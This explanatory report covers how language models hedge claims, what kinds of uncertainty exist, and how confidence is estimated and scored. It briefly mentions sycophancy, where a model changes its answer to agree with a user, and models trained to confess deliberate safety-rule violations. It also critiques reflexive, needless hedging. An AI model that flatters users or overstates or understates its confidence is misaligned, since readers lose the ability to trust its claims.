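# How language models express uncertainty, and how to make their qualifiers track reliability

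## What a qualifier tells the reader

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, qualify some claims with "probably" or "I think" and state others flatly. Readers take this as a sign of how sure the writer is, and use it to decide what to rely on and what to check. That works only if the qualifiers are attached to the less reliable claims, and language models often put them elsewhere. Linguists have studied qualifying words since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have more recently begun to ask how a model could use them accurately.

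Suppose someone preparing a talk asks a model for Paraguay's capital, the death toll of its war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, and its population. The capital is a settled fact. Historians still argue about the death toll, and the population changes every year. The model could answer flatly:

> Asunción is the capital of Paraguay. The war of 1864–1870 killed more than half of the population. Paraguay has 6,109,644 inhabitants.

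It could hedge everything:

> I believe the capital of Paraguay is Asunción. The war of 1864–1870 may have killed more than half of the population. Paraguay probably has about 6.1 million inhabitants.

Or it could hedge only where there is a reason to:

> Asunción is the capital of Paraguay. Historians disagree about how many people died in the war of 1864–1870, with estimates from under a fifth of the population to more than half. The 2022 census counted about 6.1 million inhabitants, and there may be a newer figure.

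The flat version states three claims in the same tone, so a reader can't tell which are more reliable. The seven-digit population figure adds to the problem because its precision makes it look like a recent count. The fully hedged version has much the same problem, because a qualifier on every sentence doesn't show which claims are more reliable, and the reader is left to check all three or none.

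With the selective version, the speaker can put Asunción straight on a slide, run a quick search for the population, and give the death toll as a range. The plain sentence about the capital also tells the speaker more when the sentences around it have qualifiers. These benefits depend on the model hedging the right claims. If the model had hedged the capital and stated the death toll flatly, the speaker would have checked the wrong claim, and an answer with no hedges would have done less harm.

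### Hedges, strengtheners and disclaimers

A *hedge*, or qualifier, is a word or phrase that lowers the certainty with which a writer states a claim. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) traces the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that membership of a category is a matter of degree and that hedges make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. This report follows the linguist Bruce Fraser, who later described hedging as a way for speakers to adjust how far they commit to a statement.

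A *strengthener* raises expressed certainty. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. Boosters such as "undoubtedly" mark a claim as certain, while factive verbs such as "know" or "realise" presuppose that it is true, which makes them easier to miss. Phrases that name a source can strengthen or weaken a claim, depending on the source. A population figure is more credible with "according to the 2022 census" attached than with "according to a forum post", which undermines it.

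Researchers can use ready-made lists to count these words across thousands of answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear" among its hedges and "clearly" and "definitely" among its boosters, and skips any match with "not" or "never" in the three words before it. Such a list can find a hedge but can't show whether the claim warranted one. It also misses the confidence expressed by sentences with no marker. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues point out that a speaker who says "Mo will pass the exam" has already expressed some confidence. The useful measure is therefore a claim's *decisiveness*, the probability a reader would give it based only on its wording.

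A *disclaimer* is a standard caution attached to a whole answer or product, such as a line under the chat window saying that the system can make mistakes. The line may be true and worth printing, but it applies equally to Asunción and the death toll, so it can't help a reader judge which is more reliable.

A *reflexive hedge* qualifies a particular claim out of habit, even though the model has good reason to state the claim plainly. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives an example. Asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a model replies that this is a complex question with many differing perspectives. OpenAI wants the model to reply, "Yes, of course they should!"

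*Abstention* means declining to answer instead of giving a hedged answer. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from supplied documents, ties abstention to defects in the information, such as documents that give only two people's salaries when the question is about a city's average income. A hedged guess would be of little use there. In the Paraguay case, a model that abstained on the population would withhold a census figure that is good enough for many purposes.

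### Hedges that are only polite

People hedge for reasons unrelated to doubt. Someone who says "You might have misread the contract" may be quite sure that the other person did. Ulmer and colleagues list several of these reasons in their review of the linguistics. Speakers soften what they say to a manager or a teacher, and they hedge more when the consequences are serious. Hedging also protects them, because they lose less if a tentative claim turns out false. Strengtheners have social uses too, mainly persuasion.

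People who know each other can usually tell whether a hedge expresses tact or doubt. A chatbot's reader has fewer clues. Models learn their phrasing from human text, which includes hedges used for courtesy and self-protection, and nothing on the screen distinguishes a "might" that reflects a shaky claim from one that reflects politeness. If the same hedge would have appeared with a solid claim, the reader learns nothing about reliability from it.

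Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague or noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy or to placate someone, and treats them as a breach of honesty. That seems right, though plenty of empty hedges are filler and involve no evasion.

### Four reasons for doubt

When a hedge does reflect doubt, the reader still needs to know what kind. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a single confidence score isn't enough to determine the wording, because "It depends on what you meant by X" and "I do not recall X" may have the same score but call for different responses.

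| Reason for doubt | Example | Words that fit | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | The MD5 hash (a string of characters computed from a text) of "gremlin" | "I'm not sure; a hashing tool will give it to you" | Look it up or compute it |
| The question is ambiguous | Who is on the Giants' roster? | "Do you mean San Francisco, New York or Yomiuri?" | Say which |
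| Experts disagree | Does fasting help people with diabetes? | "The research points both ways" | Weigh the arguments |
| The fact may have changed | Which club does Messi play for? | "When my information was collected, it was…" | Check a current source |

"I'm not sure" best fits a lack of knowledge, where the answer is available elsewhere but the model doesn't have it. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which classifies doubt by what a system should do about it, recommends that the model either abstain or consult an outside source in this case. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) also distinguishes a missing fact from a missing ability. A model that has the facts but cannot work out the answer may need to reason for longer, and another document will not help.

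A model may have all the relevant information and still be unable to answer an ambiguous question. It could have the rosters of all three Giants teams but no way to tell which team the user means, and putting "probably" before one roster would misdescribe that problem. OpenAI wants the model to ask which team, unless the conversation has already shown which one the user follows. For "popular colleges in Rochester", it wants the model to assume Rochester, New York, answer, and mention the assumption. In general, the model should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a clarifying question.

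When experts disagree, a model's qualifier should make clear that the field is unsettled. For example, small studies have reported that fasting benefits people with diabetes, while other advice warns them against it, and a reader deciding what to do needs to know both. "I'm not sure whether fasting helps people with diabetes" wrongly suggests that a better-informed source would know. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) calls for a neutral summary of the competing positions in such cases, and for a direct answer with no added doubt where the sources agree.

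Sources can also appear to disagree when there is no dispute. Cattan and colleagues give the example of whether public transport is faster than driving in cities. Web pages give opposite answers because the answer depends on the city. The researchers' test is whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers at once. If so, the model should combine them without describing a debate. Pages that say 35, 37 and 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage fail this test, since only one total can be current. They still aren't evidence of a controversy, because the pages date from different times, and the reader mostly wants the newest count.

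Facts that change pose another problem because the model may show no doubt about them. A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained before 2023 that favours Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's club over Inter Miami. All of its training data may have supported that answer. The answer needs a qualifier because a player's club can change, and the model's confidence might never reflect that.

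Paraguay's population shows how reasons for doubt can overlap. OpenAI uses it as an example of outdated knowledge, faulting a model that gives the 2022 census count as the current population and preferring one that searches the web and reports roughly 6.97 million for January 2025. But that is 14% more than the census count, and no country in Paraguay's position grows that much in two or three years, so most of the gap must come from how the two figures were produced. A reader told only "this may be out of date" will expect the number to be off by a percent or two. Naming the census, as the selective answer did, at least shows the reader what to compare the next figure with.

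Some doubt is impossible to remove. Yang and colleagues give the example of a fair coin, where no further information would improve on a forecast of 50% heads. OpenAI's list of causes includes private information and predictions about the future. "I don't know" is accurate in these cases but a little misleading, since it hints that someone else does.

A model can also look uncertain when a question has many right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* gives the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model might say camel one time and scorpion the next, and it should give either answer without a hedge.

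### Calibration and discrimination

A model can also give its confidence as a number, which makes it easier to define a good confidence signal. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If it is well calibrated, 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination.

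Yona and colleagues use a simple case to show that even perfectly calibrated qualifiers may not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A system answers a hundred questions, attaches "60% sure" to every answer, and gets sixty right, so its calibration is perfect. But a reader who sees one of those answers learns only that it comes from a batch in which four in ten are wrong, which a single disclaimer could have conveyed. The qualifiers don't help the system's operator decide which answers to withhold, either. Letting the system answer everything means accepting forty errors, and making it abstain whenever it is only 60% sure means losing sixty correct answers.

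Suppose a second system also gets sixty out of a hundred answers right. It gives fifty answers 96% and gets forty-eight of them right, and it gives the other fifty 24% and gets twelve right. It is as well calibrated as the first system, but its reader can use most of the high-rated answers and check the rest. Discrimination can also exist without calibration. A system that gave the same two groups 99% and 80% would overstate its reliability on both, but a reader familiar with its ratings could still use them to sort the answers. Researchers score the two properties with separate formulas.

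If a model puts "probably" in every sentence, the word may match the model's overall error rate quite well, but readers can't use it to tell which sentences are more reliable.

Both properties compare the signal with the world, but it can also be compared with the model's own state. *Intrinsic confidence* is how sure the model is, judged by its own behaviour. Researchers usually estimate it by asking the same question repeatedly and seeing how often the answers agree. Yona and colleagues propose the goal of *faithful uncertainty*, in which the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it. They compare this to a doctor, whom patients trust without expecting omniscience, as long as the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis still being tested. The standard is lower than accuracy, which they argue makes it attainable. It also allows a model to state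 a falsehood without a qualifier if it would give the same false answer every time.

### Two failures of one signal

A model makes an *unmarked error* when it states a false claim without a qualifier to warn the reader, and an *unnecessary hedge* when it qualifies a claim it had good grounds to state plainly. Anthropic's constitution covers both by requiring that Claude avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has".

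OpenAI ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Its examples with hashes follow the same order. The hash of "hello" is all over the web, and opening a correct answer with "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. Inventing a hash for "gremlin" is a violation, which OpenAI calls worse without "I believe". The ranking doesn't specify how much worse each step is, and that surely depends on the stakes. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does, with more care where a mistake could lose money or harm someone's health.

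An error can appear without a qualifier for two reasons. Sometimes the model gives conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly, but its wording doesn't show this. Better wording would have warned the reader. In other cases, called *confident errors*, the model's intrinsic confidence is high but the claim is false, so no hedge based on that confidence will warn the reader about it.

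Unnecessary hedges make necessary ones less informative because both use the same words. A reader who has seen "I believe" in front of Canberra and Asunción has less reason to stop at it in front of a drug dose, and may also tune out repeated warnings. Training a model to hedge more will mark some errors that used to go unmarked, but it will also put hedges on correct claims. Reducing both unmarked errors and unnecessary hedges takes a model that is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or wording that makes fuller use of the model's existing ability to do so.

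## How a model's confidence is estimated

A model can hedge the right claims only if the system can tell which ones are likely to be wrong. Researchers estimate this from four sources: the probabilities the model computes as it writes, the agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, the percentage it gives when asked how confident it is, and the values computed inside the network. These sources can give different estimates for the same claim, and all of them miss some errors.

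### Token probabilities

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. If it assigns 0.8 to "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is", that 0.8 can serve as its confidence. Getting this number takes no extra computation.

Reading confidence from token probabilities works best with multiple-choice questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, ended each prompt with "Answer: Option (", so that the next token would be a letter, and read the probability of every option from a single run. In ordinary prose, the model assigns probabilities to specific wordings rather than to the claim they express. "1874", "in 1874" and "She was born in 1874" all give the same birth year, but the probability is split among them. Each extra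 word also multiplies the total by another number below 1, so a low score may reflect only unusual wording.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a way to score a model's claim instead of its phrasing. The method shows the model its own answer, then reads the probability the model gives to "True" as the next token (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*). This takes one more run of the model. Yona and colleagues cite the work as evidence that modern models can supply well-calibrated confidence.

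Outsiders often can't use either version because many commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide the probabilities (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*).

### Agreement among repeated answers

Anyone who can send a model questions can estimate its confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often it gives each answer. Suppose someone asks a model twenty times for the birth year of a little-known painter, with the randomness setting high enough for the answers to vary. If the model answers 1874 thirteen times and gives other years seven times, its estimated confidence in 1874 is 13/20, or 0.65, which might justify a "probably".

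The count is right only if different wordings of the same year count as the same answer. Suppose that, of the thirteen answers, five read "1874", four read "in 1874", three read "She was born in 1874" and one reads "The year was 1874". A program that compares exact strings would find that the largest group has five members and report a confidence of 0.25. The model would then seem very unsure of a year it gave in most of its answers.

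*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups answers by meaning before counting them. A second, smaller model checks each pair of answers, and two answers share a group if each implies the other. "She was born in the 1870s" follows from "She was born in 1874" but doesn't imply it, so it goes in a separate group even though the two are compatible. If *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*, the score is −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread across groups. In the painter's case, simple agreement is 0.65 whichever years the seven dissenting answers give. Semantic entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.89 if four of them give 1876 and three give 1871, and 1.33 if all seven give different years.

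Some methods replace the implication check with a general measure of how similar two sentences are. In Wang and Zhang's tests, these methods were generally worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because a sentence with "1874" looks almost the same as one with "1876". For longer answers, SelfCheckGPT measures how strongly the other samples contradict each sentence, which suits a system that has to hedge each claim separately.

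Generating twenty samples takes about twenty times as much computation as generating one answer, and comparing them takes more. The result is still rough, because another batch of twenty could easily contain eleven or fifteen answers of 1874. With five samples, simple agreement can only change in steps of 0.2.

### Stated percentages

Asking the model how sure it is takes much less computation. The prompt tells it to follow its answer with something like "Confidence: 78%", which adds only a few tokens and works with any chatbot. But the model generates that figure the same way as the rest of its text, and Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication.

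Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) provided early support for asking models to state their confidence as a percentage in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They tested models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude after training on human feedback, which can distort token probabilities. On three sets of questions, the stated percentages were usually better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error.

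Later results vary widely. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two families on 100 trivia questions. It scored the confidence percentages they stated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). The percentages reached 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three extra samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different answers would have changed these figures a lot. Rewording the confidence question without changing its meaning shifted the percentages for the same answers by 4 to 8 points on average. A system that hedged every answer under 80% would have changed its decision on 4% to 9% of them.

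*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to guess an author's age and found that their stated confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o it was negative, so these models tended to give higher percentages when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 stayed close to 88% throughout. The models' average confidence ranged from about 62% to 88%, and a percentage was more useful for identifying the model than for judging whether its answer was right. The task may explain some of the difference from the trivia results, since a model can't recall a stored fact when it guesses someone's age from their prose.

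### Probes and trained heads

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its *activations* or hidden state. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, label each of the model's answers right or wrong, and fit the probe to predict the label. The fitted probe then scores new answers. If researchers also adjust the model itself during fitting, the classifier is usually called a trained head.

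A probe mainly requires labelled examples and access to the network's internals, which the public doesn't have for most commercial models. Once trained, it needs very little computation to produce a score, and can do so before the model has written anything. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) used a simple linear probe to separate questions a model knew from questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. The AUROC was 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.890 for the larger Gemma-4-31B. That comparison leaves out questions a model gets right only some of the time, where a hedge would be most useful.

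Probes tend to do worse on questions unlike their training examples, and researchers disagree about why.

### A comparison of methods that need only text

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that work without access to a model's internals. They tested the methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of four collections: trivia, multi-step questions, questions within a conversation, and multiple-choice questions designed to provoke false answers. Methods that needed repeated answers used five samples. GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers. The table gives averages over the three open-ended collections. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

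| Method | Samples | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words converted to numbers | 1 | 0.70 | 25 points |
| One stated percentage | 1 | 0.72 | 23 points |
| Percentages shared among several candidate answers | 1 | 0.77 | 14 points |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.76 | 16 points |
| Percentages shared among candidates, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 9 points |
| SteerConf, which asks under more and less cautious prompts | Several | 0.83 | 16 points |

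One method asks the model for several candidate answers and has it divide 100% among them and "None of the above". It did slightly better than semantic entropy and used one call instead of five. The calibration figure for semantic entropy deserves less weight, because entropy isn't a probability and must first be converted into one.

Hedging words ranked last, which is a problem for ordinary readers, who usually see only the words. Qwen3-4B answered about 26% of the hard multi-step questions correctly, and its single stated percentages had a calibration error of 64 points. Dividing the percentages among candidate answers cut the error to 20 points.

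No method was best on every dataset. On the multiple-choice set, the best method had the model argue for each option before rating them all. It reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

These methods use the model without further training, whereas Yax and colleagues trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy, then examined what the models had learned. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and an arithmetic set the researchers generated. Counting versions with four and ten options separately, there were five datasets. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so that the task tested what they knew.

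The researchers kept whole topics out of the training data. For example, a model trained on surgery and pharmacology was tested on ophthalmology. For each question, they computed the model's *accuracy*, the probability it assigned to the correct option, and its *consistency*. Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one. They trained each model, with a linear head on its final layer, to predict its accuracy before it answered.

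Before training, the models' stated percentages were almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73. Some of the gain may come from the change of format, since the first figure is for written percentages and the second is for the output of a trained head.

The 0.73 covers some questions where confidence tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, and others where it tracked accuracy more closely. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The model reliably chose the same wrong option on many medical questions, so its accuracy on them was near zero, but its trained confidence never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score from guessing among four options.

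Distance from the training data seems to explain the difference. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a single digit, and the training data included single-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. The training data had nothing as similar to ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medical or academic questions, their confidence also tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tracked consistency relative to accuracy.

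Consistency tracking appeared early in training, while accuracy tracking appeared later and only on the training questions and similar ones. Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to a first-person view, in which the model reads its own state, and accuracy tracking to the view of an observer who has seen the model's past results on a topic.

The head could have been just picking up the option probabilities, which the network computes from its final layer. To test this, the head was moved to the middle of the network. Consistency tracking remained, but most of the accuracy tracking disappeared, and the overall correlation fell to 0.55.

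These results come from small, compressed models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and larger models that reason at length may behave differently. Developers still have reason to test a trained confidence score on topics far from its training data, because good results on familiar topics may not carry over.

### Why consistency misses confident errors

The calculation of consistency doesn't use the correct answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. By Yax and colleagues' formula, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

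If all twenty answers about the painter give the same wrong year, the estimated confidence is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. Another hundred samples would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be misleading.

In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. A model can learn falsehoods in its training text as firmly as facts, and it can also learn misleading associations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a model produces a falsehood from a strong association, its internal processing resembles the recall of a fact.

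Catching a confident error therefore takes information from outside the model's own distribution of answers. The arithmetic results suggest that records of the model's past mistakes on similar questions can help. A second model can also help. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues in which even a weaker model's answers added useful information. A web search would often be simpler than either approach.

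### Do models hold a readable truth signal?

Yax and colleagues suspect that some errors can't be detected from inside the model. Other researchers think the model contains a signal about truth that its answers don't fully reflect, and that better probes could extract it.

Some of the best evidence for such a signal comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but it barely beat chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all these cases together worked on every one, so the earlier failure doesn't rule out a general signal.

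A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that early-layer probes trained on plain statements classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, while middle-layer probes classified them well. Testing only the early layers would therefore have been misleading about how well probes can handle negation.

But these experiments mostly use statements such as "A triangle has three sides", which the model has surely learned. A probe that separates them from obvious falsehoods may be detecting agreement with what the model learned, in which case it would also give a high score to a falsehood the model learned just as firmly. Ying and colleagues also found that pushing the network along the most general truth direction slightly worsened its performance, so the model may not use that signal when it answers.

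Bhandari and colleagues tested probes on three small models' own answers, which is closer to what hedging requires. Because answer length can reveal which answers are wrong, they appended "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the label was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each label. After training on one trivia collection, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second collection and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which asks about obscure subjects. They beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons. This is evidence that the signal transfers between collections, though 0.57 is barely better than guessing. Length could still affect the results. If long answers tend to be wrong, a probe can learn that "False" fits long answers, and the non-linear probes that did best here can readily learn such combinations.

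A probe can also do well without finding any information beyond what the question and answer already show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes when models wrote their own answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the question, such as its topic and difficulty category. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. The gain was under 0.005 on a second task, where the output signals were already close to perfect.

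*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) originally reported a larger advantage, with an AUROC of 0.693 for a direction in the activations and 0.578 for token probabilities. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the original figures are weak evidence for a hidden signal.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* offers better support, using a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The wrong positions could not be identified from the proposed answer alone. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59. On long paths, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54. The activations held extra information, but mainly where the model had made some progress towards the answer.

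Yona and colleagues conjecture that no probe will separate truths from errors perfectly. In the studies of factual questions they reviewed, most confidence signals had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. They also cite an attempt to train models to confess their faults, which worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but didn't generalize to factual errors. This is consistent with the model having no internal record of its factual errors, but the training may also have failed to teach the model to use a record that exists.

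On balance, the evidence supports the view that a model's activations show whether it is drawing on something it learned. There is much less reason to expect them to show when what it firmly learned is false. Cheang and colleagues similarly conclude that activations mainly reflect the recall of stored knowledge. A more decisive test would use only answers that a model repeats every time, some right and some wrong, on topics absent from the probe's training data. Consistency could not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, so a probe that did, and that also beat simple features of the text, would be strong evidence of a truth signal.

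## Scoring stated confidence against correct answers

To check a confidence signal, researchers collect many answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the marks with the confidence values. The method is the same whether the confidence came from repeated answers, a stated percentage or a probe. Several scores summarise the comparison, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

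An invented example shows how. A system answers 100 questions, gets 68 right, and gives one of three percentages with each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

### Reliability diagrams

A *reliability diagram* plots stated confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. If a system is perfectly calibrated, all its points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point for the 50% answers is on the diagonal, and the points for the 70% and 90% answers are ten percentage points below it, which means the system is overconfident at those two confidence levels. When a system uses many percentages, researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and plot one point for each bin.

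The diagram shows where the overconfidence is, but it needs an accompanying bar chart to show how many answers each point represents. The number matters because a point based on 20 answers can easily be off by ten percentage points by chance.

A diagram can also look excellent when discrimination is poor. Yona and colleagues simulated a model whose curve stays close to the diagonal even though many of its right and wrong answers have similar confidence.

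### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (*nₖ* / *N*) × |*accₖ* − *confₖ*|

Here *nₖ* is the number of answers in bin *k*, *N* is the total number of answers, *accₖ* is the share of correct answers in the bin, and *confₖ* is the average stated confidence in the bin. For the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, so the stated confidence is off by eight percentage points on average.

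ECE ignores direction, so a system that was underconfident by the same amounts would also score 0.08. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. Suppose a bin holds ten answers at 81%, all of them right, and ten at 89%, of which seven are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the higher-confidence answers are less reliable. Narrower bins would reveal this but hold fewer answers each. Wang and Zhang used ten bins to compare 24 methods.

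Small samples also inflate the score, because random gaps between stated confidence and accuracy raise it in either direction. A perfectly calibrated system that gave the same three percentages to the same numbers of answers would still have an average ECE of about 0.05. An ECE of 0.08 on 100 answers is therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration.

The biggest problem with ECE appears when the system gives 68% for every answer, like the earlier system that was "60% sure" of everything. All the answers then fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 68%, so the ECE is exactly 0. A developer who chose between models on ECE alone could reward uniform hedging.

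### The Brier score

The *Brier score* compares the stated confidence with the outcome one answer at a time, so it needs no bins:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

The Brier score is the average of (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)² over all answers, where *cᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i* and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Before averaging, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, while at 50% either outcome adds 0.25. In the example, the squared differences sum to 8.5 for the 90% answers, 7.5 for the 70% answers and 5 for the 50% answers, so the score is 21/100, or 0.21.

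A system minimizes its expected Brier score by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. If that probability is *p* and the system states *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which equals (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on *c*, and it is zero when *c* = *p*, so overstating or understating confidence raises the expected score. This property also makes the Brier score attractive as a training reward.

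The system that always gives 68% scores 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.218, slightly worse than the other system's 0.210. The difference is small because two larger effects partly cancel: sorting the answers into groups with different accuracy lowers the other system's score by 0.0156, and overconfidence raises it by 0.008. From the totals alone, a reader might conclude that the systems were about equally useful.

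Brier scores also depend heavily on how many questions the model gets right. In one of Wang and Zhang's trivia tests, Qwen3-4B answered about 48% correctly and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 89%. If each model had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, the scores would have been 0.25 and 0.10. DeepSeek would look far better, even though neither model's confidence would help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It is fairer to compare each model's score with the score it would get by always stating its overall accuracy.

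### AUROC

AUROC, the measure of discrimination used in the previous section, comes from pairing every right answer with every wrong one, with ties worth half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The example has 68 × 32 = 2,176 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,060 of them and lower confidence in 400, and 716 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,060 + 358)/2,176, or about 0.65. About a third of the pairs are ties because the system uses only three percentages. When every answer gets 68%, all the pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

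AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it can't detect miscalibration. The table adds two more versions of the example to show this. One replaces the stated 90% and 70% with the actual shares of correct answers, 80% and 60%. The other subtracts 40 percentage points from every value.

| Confidence given to the three groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 50% | 0.08 | 0.210 | 0.65 |
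| 68% for every answer | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| 80%, 60%, 50% | 0 | 0.202 | 0.65 |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 0.32 | 0.306 | 0.65 |

With the lowered values, a reader would see 50% beside answers that are right 80% of the time and might discard them. This mismatch doesn't affect AUROC. It is fairly easy to fix, because a developer with a set of graded answers can measure how often the answers at each stated percentage are correct and relabel them accordingly. Wang and Zhang reserved 50 questions from each collection for this kind of adjustment. Relabelling that keeps the order can't raise AUROC, so separating right answers from wrong ones more reliably requires a better confidence signal.

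Yona and colleagues note that cognitive scientists draw the same distinction in people, and that some consider discrimination, which they call *resolution*, a better guide than calibration to how well people judge their own knowledge. Several of the studies Yona and colleagues cite found only a weak correlation between calibration and discrimination in language models, so a good ECE is little reason to expect a good AUROC.

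### What it costs to remove errors

Neither score directly shows an operator how many correct answers a system must withhold to eliminate the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting this tradeoff as a *utility-error curve*. The system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and the threshold rises from 0 to 1. At each setting, the plot shows the share of all questions answered correctly (the utility) against the share answered wrongly.

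In the 100-answer example, the curve starts at 68 right and 32 wrong. Withholding the 50% answers leaves 58 right and 22 wrong, and withholding the 70% answers as well leaves 40 right and 10 wrong. Cutting the errors from 32 to 10 also removes 28 of the 68 right answers, or 41%. If every answer had a stated confidence of 68%, a threshold could only keep all of them or none. Withholding answers at random until ten errors remained would leave about 21 right answers, so using the three percentages keeps about 19 more, even though they are overconfident.

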